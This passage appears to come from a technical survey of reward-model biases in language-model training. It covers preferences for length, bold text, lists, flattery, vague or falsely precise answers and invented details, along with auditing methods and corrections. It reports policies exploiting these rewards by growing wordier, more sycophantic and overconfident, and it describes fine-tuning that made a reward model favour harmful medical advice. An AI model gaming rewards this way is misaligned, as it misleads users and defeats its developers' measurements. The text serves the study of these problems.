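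Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of nearly 40 reward models, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where style favored the wrong answer and guessing would be right half the time. In one example, a different reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it false but lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a vague closing clause to the false version raised it to 4.66.

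A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers graded by GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs favored bold in 57.5% of edited pairs and lists in 51%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Bold pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised the preference for bold to 88%, and list pairs amounting to 0.14%, or roughly 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

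They interpret the 57.5% as evidence that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias. That evidence is weak, because with 200 pairs a judge with no preference would land at least this far from 50% by chance about one time in 30.

### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to exploit a reward model is best-of-n sampling, where a language model generates $n$ answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reward model they had biased toward bold text and lists. As $n$ rose from 1 to 256, with the language model unchanged, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

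Training had a much larger effect. The experiment started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the preference-based stage. In offline DPO, the starting checkpoint generated five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and the policy trained on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the latest policy generated the answers for each round. The experiment also included a policy trained with PPO.

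| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 | 28.8 |

Iterative DPO produced more than six times as many answers with bold text as offline DPO, using the same reward model and the same number of prompts. A rough calculation suggests that the reward model seldom had a bold answer to choose at first. Only 0.37% of the starting checkpoint's answers had bold text, so if the five answers to a prompt were independent, fewer than 2% of prompts would yield even one. Once 4% of answers have bold text, about 18% of prompts yield at least one. Offline DPO never reaches this stage because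 it takes all its answers from the starting checkpoint. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which reset the penalty for drifting to zero.

GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems and HumanEval is a set of programming problems, so all three provide independent outcomes. Scores on them changed little, and some fell, while the win rate on AlpacaEval roughly tripled. AlpacaEval's length control doesn't correct for GPT-4's bias toward bold text and lists, so formatting probably accounts for some of the gain. Better answers may account for some of it too, because chat answers can become clearer or more complete without the model getting better at mathematics.

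Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much bold text as data deliberately biased in an attack. Another team ran iterative DPO from the same checkpoint with the same settings, but used a reward model trained on a larger set of preferences with no added biased pairs. Their policy used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%.

To correct the reward model, Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN's two heads, replacing the token count with counts of bold words and list items. Bold text is so rare that many batches of training data contained none, which made the correlation impossible to calculate, so they grouped the formatted pairs together. The preference for bold in edited pairs fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting all the formatted pairs reduced the biases just as much but discarded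 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in every RewardBench category. They didn't train a policy with the corrected reward model, so its effect on a model's habits remains untested.

### One starting checkpoint, three reward models

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected about 40,000 human comparisons. They trained one reward model on comparisons from general, scientific and coding questions, mostly in English, and another on comparisons from conversations in 13 other languages. They used an earlier NVIDIA reward model as a baseline.

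They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct against each of the three reward models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO. The model was already a finished chat model, so the results show the effect of only this extra round of reinforcement learning. The runs also differed in their training prompts. The table gives averages per answer on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, with the benchmark score in the last column.

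| | Characters | Headings | Bold markers | List items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
| English reward model | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual reward model | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Baseline reward model | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

The policy trained with the English reward model wrote much longer and more heavily formatted answers than those in the reward model's training data. In the three English subsets, preferred answers averaged between 1,800 and 2,300 characters, with fewer than 0.3 headings and at most about seven list items. Harder prompts explain part of the difference, since the starting checkpoint also wrote long answers on Arena Hard. But on MT Bench, which is easier, the trained policy averaged 6,920 characters, while the starting checkpoint averaged 1,828, close to the training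 data. The annotators had judged few answers as long as the trained policy's, if any, so the reward model was extrapolating from a preference for answers that were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones.

Raw counts exaggerate the increase in lists under the English reward model. The number of list items more than doubled, but the answers became more than three times as long, so list items per 1,000 characters fell from 3.4 to 2.3. By the same measure, bold markers barely rose, from 1.8 to 2.0, and headings rose from 0.2 to 0.9. With the baseline reward model, answers grew by only 18%, while bold markers per 1,000 characters rose from 1.8 to 3.4 and list items from 3.4 to 4.4. An auditor who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the English reward model favored lists most strongly, when its main effect was to make answers longer.

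Not all of this could have been predicted from the preference data alone. In the multilingual subset, preferred answers had 3.6 times as many headings as the others and 77% more bold markers, the widest gaps in any subset. The policy trained with the multilingual reward model used more headings than before, but slightly less bold text.

RM-Bench's style variants were more informative. When both answers were concise, the English reward model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was detailed. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Markdown had a smaller effect: when both answers were detailed, adding it to the wrong one lowered the English reward model's accuracy by 7.5 points and the multilingual one's by 4.0. Length was thus the English reward model's main weakness in these tests, and the policy exploited it. Liu, Yao and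 colleagues found a similar link in four other reward models. The more accurate the reward model was on hard comparisons, the less the resulting policy's benchmark score depended on style.

It is hard to tell how much of the 24.6-point gain under the English reward model reflects better answers, because an LLM judge assigns the score and such judges tend to give higher scores to long, formatted answers. The multilingual reward model's gain of 7.4 points is smaller but more convincing, since the answers became slightly shorter and had fewer lists.

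Wang and colleagues defend the longer answers by arguing that readers can skip what they don't need and that beginners benefit from explanations they didn't ask for. Their example is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text. The starting checkpoint wrote a tune and explained it briefly. The policy trained with the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composing. Some of the added material is wrong, and beginners are the readers least likely to notice. For example, the policy wrote that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone, when it raises the note by an octave.

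### Style control in public rankings

Formatting can also affect users' votes on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the group that ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has a strength $s$. Style control adds a term for each of four style features: the numbers of tokens, list elements, headings and bold elements.

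$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{norm}\left(\frac{f_k^A - f_k^B}{f_k^A + f_k^B}\right)$$

Here $f_k^A$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer, and "norm" rescales the result so that the coefficients $c_k$ are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

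The fitted coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headings and 0.056 for bold text. Much of the apparent preference for Markdown was therefore associated with longer answers.

With length included, an answer one unit higher on all three Markdown features would win an otherwise even contest about 52% of the time, far below the 59.5% implied by Movva and colleagues' regression. The two analyses used different votes and measured formatting differently. That regression also has no terms for the models' strengths, which probably explains part of the gap.

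Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of votes, a difference of 0.49 on the regression's scale. A's answers are typically one unit higher on all four features. The style terms add up to 0.32, which leaves a difference in strength of 0.17, so the style-controlled win rate is 54%.

Whether 54% is fairer than 62% depends on whether the extra length and formatting made the answers better. Like the length corrections, the regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Style control removes credit for real quality when better content tends to occur with the features it counts, or when the formatting itself makes an answer easier to use, as numbered steps often do in installation instructions.

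In the published rankings, style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The votes alone can't show how much of either change corrected a bias. Style control can also leave biases in place because it adjusts only for the features it counts. Those didn't include tables, for example, which became more common in one revision of Gemini.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. It reports a coefficient of −0.004 for the number of emoji, which is practically zero, and 0.029 for a very positive tone. Arena's voters therefore don't seem to share GPT-4's bias toward emoji. However, a language model assigned the tone labels and may have treated emoji as a sign of enthusiasm, in which case the tone terms would absorb some of the emoji's effect.

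Some influences are safer to subtract. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two new terms for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat: one for the answer shown on the left, and one for a model from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. An answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so removing that effect loses nothing. The case for removing the company effect is less clear, since users may have good reason to want a reply consistent with the earlier ones.

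LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial could show some users an answer with a list and others the same answer as a paragraph. This would measure how much the list affects votes, but not whether it helps the reader.

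## Flattery, vagueness and hedging: testing what a reward model likes

A short script can remove the bolding from an answer without changing its words, so edited pairs for formatting are easy to make. Removing flattery or vagueness requires rewriting the answer. Auditors usually leave this to a language model, which may also tidy the grammar, change the length or correct a mistake. If the reward then changes, the auditor can't tell which edit was responsible.

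A procedure called RATE reduces this problem by comparing two rewrites of each answer, instead of comparing one rewrite with the original. A language model first adds flattery to the original answer, then rewrites the result to remove the flattery. Suppose the original scores 2.0, the flattering rewrite 2.9 and the rewrite without flattery 2.6. Comparing the flattering rewrite with the original would attribute 0.9 to flattery. Comparing the two rewrites attributes 0.3 to flattery and the other 0.6 to the rewriter's incidental changes.

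### Five features, and what people thought of them

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a reader needs specifics.

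Four reward models scored the answers in each pair. All four had been trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, released by the developer Skywork. Three commercial chat models also chose the better answer in each pair. Three people judged every pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human choice. For the vagueness pairs, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise.

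The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs.

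The sycophancy results show why an auditor needs both the overall rate and the pair-by-pair disagreement. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, so on average the reward models had no excess preference for flattery. But they disagreed with people on 40.6% of these pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance, so they had learned little about when people welcome agreement. The commercial chat models chose the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, which matters to anyone who uses one as a judge.

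These figures somewhat overstate the gap between people and reward models. People could declare a tie, which the formula counts as not choosing the version with more of the feature, while reward models almost never tie. The published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the prompt for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since people and reward models so clearly agreed on which version was better, but if the experiment used that prompt, the structure pairs didn't isolate structure.

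### The training data and the repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to look for the source of these preferences. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. As with bold text in the previous section, a slight imbalance in the data seems to have become a strong preference. In the edited pairs, greater length correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and +0.67 with the reward models'. Averaged over the five features, the correlations were −0.12 and +0.36.

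This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody trained a reward model on balanced data to see whether the preferences disappeared. The preferences could also come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on different base models. Those built on Qwen differed from those built on Gemma or Llama in how they weighed agency against communion (roughly, achievement against connection), and training on 100,000 preferences didn't close the gap. The paper studied values rather than surface features, but a reward model could inherit a preference for a style in the same way.

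Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on these pairs, with the original preferred answer still marked as better. Each repair used 500 to 1,000 counterexamples.

Training on the counterexamples reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. In the counterexamples, the answer with the feature is always the rejected one. Penalizing vagueness this way is reasonable, but people had liked structure as often as the reward models did, so the training overcorrected. An auditor should measure what people prefer before deciding which preferences to train away.

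One repair used 1,500 counterexamples to address length, jargon and vagueness together. The resulting reward models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, the version with jargon just over 23% and the vague version 38.5%. Their RewardBench scores fell by only about 0.9%.

However, a stable benchmark score is weak evidence that a repair did no other damage. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite answer was marked as better. Before this training, the model scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 test pairs, by an average of 37 points. Afterward, the average gap was 3 points, and the model favored the harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs.

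They also trained versions to prefer harmful advice in one field. In test pairs covering eight fields, these versions favored harmful advice 88% and 98% of the time, but their RewardBench 2 scores fell only about 5 points from 84. The training setup differed from the one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so the results don't show that those repairs caused similar harm. But anyone who repairs a reward model should test it directly on the judgements that matter most.

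### Vague, hedged and calibrated answers

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. "The bridge has a long and varied history" is vague. It can hardly be wrong, but it doesn't answer the question. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1932" is hedged, because it gives an answer and signals doubt. Calibration is a property of many answers. When a calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time.

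A reward model can favor vague answers while penalizing hedged ones, and a policy trained on it could become both vaguer and more overconfident. An auditor who counts vagueness and hedging together as "uncertain language" might see no change.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for a penalty on hedging in five reward models. Three came from Skywork's second generation and one from AllenAI, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The researchers took questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the added uncertainty. A reward model that can tell right from wrong on the task should satisfy

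$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, which violates the last inequality. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To test calibration, the researchers attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer, then measured whether each reward model favored higher confidence on the questions it got right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the DeBERTa model.

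| Reward model | Confidence correlation | Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion | Agrees with a user's right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 0.35 | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI 8B (Llama) | 0.27 | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 8B (Qwen) | 0.18 | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2 0.6B (Qwen) | 0.07 | 43% | 84% |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 63% | 60% |

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. An explanation passed their test only if adding the behavior it named to the lower-scoring answer raised the reward and removing that behavior from the higher-scoring answer lowered it. Even after training on the results of such tests, the models' explanations passed only 38–48% of the time, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training.

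Applied to 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this method identified six suspect preferences: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. In an example of the last preference, an answer predicts that a system will reach about 70% accuracy. The edited version adds a confidence of roughly 80–90% in this estimate, a figure that doesn't appear in the question. A reward model could thus penalise honest doubt and reward made-up precision. An auditor has to compare stated confidence with how often the answers are right, because counting hedges can't detect this problem.

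He and colleagues also used the six preferences to build counterexamples for retraining. Retraining on these raised RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so additional training of any kind could account for most of the gain.

### Agreement, length and familiar writing

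The last two columns of the table above come from the sycophancy test in *One Bias After Another*. Fein and colleagues kept only questions where a reward model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to it in 24–63% of cases.

Some of this is instability rather than deference. Given how the researchers chose the questions, a model should agree with every correct suggestion. But the DeBERTa model stopped preferring the correct answer 40% of the time when the user had endorsed it, so almost any edit to the prompt may change its ranking. The AllenAI model shows deference more clearly, since it agreed with almost all correct suggestions and also with 58% of wrong ones.

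The test for length bias used grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would pick either correct version over the wrong one equally often. The DeBERTa model strongly favored the padded version. Several newer models had the opposite bias, so padding a correct answer made it more likely to lose to a short wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

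This appears to contradict the 60.1% preference for longer answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but that paper tested reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and used open-ended questions. An auditor can't assume that a length bias in one reward model, or on one kind of task, holds for another.

A reward model may also favor the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how probable an answer was under that model, relative to the median of the others. A high value means the answer reads more like that model's writing. The average strength of the correlation with reward was about 0.1, but for some combinations it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variance in reward ranks. Training on such a reward could pull a policy toward another model's phrasing without increasing any feature on an auditor's list.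 These correlations don't come from edited pairs, so they may partly reflect real differences in quality.

The researchers also tried to correct the biases inside the reward models. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's activations on hedged answers, subtracted the average on direct answers, and removed the resulting direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models, and a similar correction worked for length. Correcting sycophancy didn't work, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The strength of a correction also matters. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the confidence correlation of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered that of Skywork-V2-8B from 0.35 to 0.13.

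### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these tests except *RewardExplainer* begin with a feature that somebody suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose the features. They call each one an attribute, $A$, and measure it with edited pairs, where $y_{A=1}$ is the version of an answer with the attribute and $y_{A=0}$ the version without it:

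$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

The first measure, $R(A)$, is the average of the bonus $\delta$ from the first section, taken over prompts $x$ and answers. The second, $J(A)$, is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. An attribute is a bias if the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't, meaning $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

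The search covers one topic at a time. Several language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, so it wouldn't just list the well-known ones. After merging similar proposals, the program makes edited pairs for each attribute and calculates $R(A)$ and $J(A)$. It keeps the attributes with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$, has a language model write variations on them, and repeats the cycle. The researchers then test the remaining attributes on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies, check them manually, and run a final test on unseen prompts.

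The researchers first measured known formatting preferences in Skywork-V2-8B. The table shows $R(A)$ on a broad mixture of 512 prompts and on 64 requests for guides to everyday tasks.

| | Broad prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Link | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Affirmative opening | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Italic | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamation | −1.02 | −0.64 |
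| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

A gap of 2.30 on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to a win rate of about 91%, but an auditor who tested lists only on the broad mixture would have found no preference. This strong preference for lists may well be reasonable, since how-to guides often benefit from numbered steps.

The full search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. In the final test, ten met both criteria with statistical significance. On questions about invented events, for example, the reward model favored a quotation attributed to a named official, with no citation. When users wanted help with unethical behavior, it favored descriptions of the mistakes that get people caught. When they wanted confirmation of a conspiracy theory, it favored telling them that their vigilance showed responsible skepticism. The same reward model penalized affirmative openings such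 as "Certainly", so a test that looked only for stock phrases would have missed this form of flattery.

The strangest confirmed bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it almost by accident, after a typo in a sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling errors as an attribute. Spelling errors scored low with both the reward model ($R(A) = -0.40$) and the judge ($J(A) = 0.06$), but the search kept them, apparently because the judge's score was so low. The next variations were repeated words ($R(A) = -0.76$), extra spacing ($+0.91$) and finally triple spaces ($+0.41$, with a judge win rate of 0.03). The preference also appeared on most, but not all, other topics that called for conversational prose.

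The researchers suspected that the invented quotation was one case of a wider preference, so they wrote and tested a broader attribute themselves: specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. The reward model favored these details by 2.52 points on average, equivalent to a win rate of about 93%, while the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. An attribute found by the search can be a narrow example of a more serious bias, so an auditor should read the edited pairs and test broader descriptions.

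This result and the preference for vague answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* can both be true, even though invented details are the opposite of vague, because the reward models and questions differ. A broad overview and a fabricated detail may also be alike in making an answer look more thorough than it is.

### Imperfect edits and imperfect judges

In one edited pair from *RewardExplainer*, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly. The original answer is muddled, referring to cattle having wings but adding that they are "not naturally capable of flight". To test a preference for direct answers, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The added sentence also gives a clear, correct answer that the original lacked, so the increase can't be attributed to directness alone.

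He and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by first identifying the exact words that express a behavior and then editing only around them. Two LLM judges gave these edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only the target. These averages suggest that the method works well overall, but a particular pair may still contain unintended changes. Wang and colleagues also tried to limit side effects, by using three different rewriters. If a preference appears with all three, one rewriter's habits are unlikely to explain it, but an unintended change that naturally comes with the attribute would still appear in all three sets of edits.

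Wang and colleagues count a preference as a bias only if Claude, the judge, disagrees with the reward model, so their search can't find biases that the two models share. Flattery could be one of these, since the chat models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* often preferred sycophantic answers. Some confirmed biases are also debatable because many readers would welcome the behavior. One was advising believers in a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional if the topic distressed them, and another was explaining technical terms in parentheses.

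The search can also miss biases, because its initial proposals are based on attributes found in the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting preferences for affirmative openings, headings and lists in a reward model's scores. The language model proposed the planted attribute most often when many answers had it and many didn't. Later variations can find rarer attributes, as they did with triple spaces, but only by luck.

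### Whether a policy learns the bias

None of the edited-pair tests above trained a policy, and a reward model's preference doesn't always show up in the trained policy's writing. The odds formula from the first section shows one reason. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.41 for triple spaces multiplies their odds by about 60. If one answer in a million has them before training, about 60 in a million will have them afterward, which is too few for users to notice. So besides measuring the bonus with edited pairs, the auditor needs to know how often the starting checkpoint produces the feature.

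In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a policy from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a finished chat model. Skywork-V2-8B, one of the reward models that penalise hedging, supplied the reward. The policy's stated confidence stayed at its starting level, as did its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In this run, the bias against hedging did not make the policy overconfident.

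The model did become overconfident when the researchers subtracted a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would be uninformative. All the runs had the same starting checkpoint and reward model, so the penalty caused the change.

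The length penalty amplified the penalty on hedging, probably because hedges add tokens. The strongest length penalty subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, so a nine-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" would lower the score by about 0.7 points, on top of whatever the reward model already subtracted for it.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a shift, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, they hold the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed and vary only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction succeeds cleanly, succeeds but amplifies another feature, does harm by amplifying another feature, or overcorrects. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.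 They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported in enough detail to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

One of these was the length calibration by Huang and colleagues described earlier. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the four newer reward models ended up penalising length among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers a policy's updates compare. For three of them, this same-prompt correlation was stronger than before the correction.

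In other cases, policies do learn what edited pairs would predict. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with GRPO on RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model in which He and colleagues had found a preference for padding. They then repeated the training from the same starting models with an edited version of the reward model. The edit changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activations into a score, so that the score depended less on features such as length and sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

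| Policy | Training reward | Words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None (starting model) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

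Because the paired training runs differed only in the reward, differences between the resulting policies can be attributed to it. The original reward model made both policies wordier and somewhat more sycophantic, and the edit prevented most or all of the increase. For Qwen3-4B, the extra 57 words under the original reward came with almost no gain in judged quality, which suggests reward exploitation. The judge did not rate the policies' confidence, so the results do not show whether the edited reward made them overconfident, as the length penalty did in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

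## "Delve" and the em dash: comparing word frequencies before and after tuning

Edited pairs can show that a reward model favors a feature, but to find out whether a language model's writing has changed, an auditor has to compare its output before and after training. Words and punctuation marks are the easiest features to start with because a program can count them. Most published comparisons use a base model and a finished chat model, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

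### Measuring the change in one word

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B with Instruct, the finished chat model. Each model received the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in Instruct's.

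Suppose a word appears $c_0$ times among $N_0$ words before training and $c_1$ times among $N_1$ words after. Two common measures of the change are

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{c_1/N_1}{c_0/N_0}, \qquad \text{log-odds ratio} = \ln \frac{c_1/(N_1-c_1)}{c_0/(N_0-c_0)}$$

For "nuanced", the rate ratio is about 84 and the log-odds ratio is 4.4, the logarithm of 84. The two measures agree for rare words but not for common features. If the share of answers with a list rises from 20% to 60%, the rate triples but the odds grow sixfold. Log-odds are more useful for relating a change to a reward because, in the formula from the first section, training adds $\delta/\beta$ to a feature's log-odds.

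The logarithm of the rate ratio has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{1/c_0 + 1/c_1}$. The spacing of the published rates suggests that the base model used "nuanced" once and Instruct used it 91 times. The standard error is therefore about 1, and a 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio of 84 runs from about 12 to 600. The verb "underscore" has a smaller ratio, 29, but it appeared 7 times before tuning and 221 times after, so its interval is much narrower, from 14 to 62. Sorting words by percentage increase, as Juzek and Ward do, tends to put the rarest words, whose ratios are least certain, at the top of the list. The ratio is undefined if the first count is zero, so auditors often add 0.5 to both counts, which lowers the ratio for "nuanced" from 84 to 57.

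These intervals are still too narrow, because the formula treats each occurrence as independent, but a word that appears once in a text is more likely to appear there again. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that the base model Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated it 308 times. An auditor can account for this repetition by counting how many answers contain a word, or by resampling whole answers to estimate the error.

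Testing many words at once also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 10,000 words whose true rates haven't changed will flag about 500 of them. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Reinhart and colleagues applied it to 66 grammatical features, which lowers the threshold for each one to about 0.08%.

### Topic, length and prompts

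In Juzek and Ward's comparison, the noun "radar" was 27 times as frequent in Instruct's output as in the base model's. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic while the base model didn't. A model that has become better at staying on topic can therefore seem to have picked up a verbal habit, even when both models get the same prompts. If the habit is real, the word should be more frequent across unrelated topics.

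Dividing by the number of words doesn't fully correct for length. If every answer begins with "Certainly", the word's rate is 10 per thousand in answers of 100 words but only 2.5 per thousand in answers of 400 words. The share of answers that contain the word is 100% in both cases, so an auditor who checks it as well as the rate can see that the habit hasn't faded.

A harder problem is that base models continue a prompt instead of answering it. Prompting with half an abstract, as Juzek and Ward did, avoids this, but the chat model may then comment on the task. Llama 3 8B Instruct used the word "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, because some of its outputs began by announcing a continuation. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o delete such comments and repetitive loops, which risked adding GPT-4o's own edits to the text.

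Sampling settings also affect a model's style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode matched human style very well at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, it ranked second to last.

### Do people prefer the overused words?

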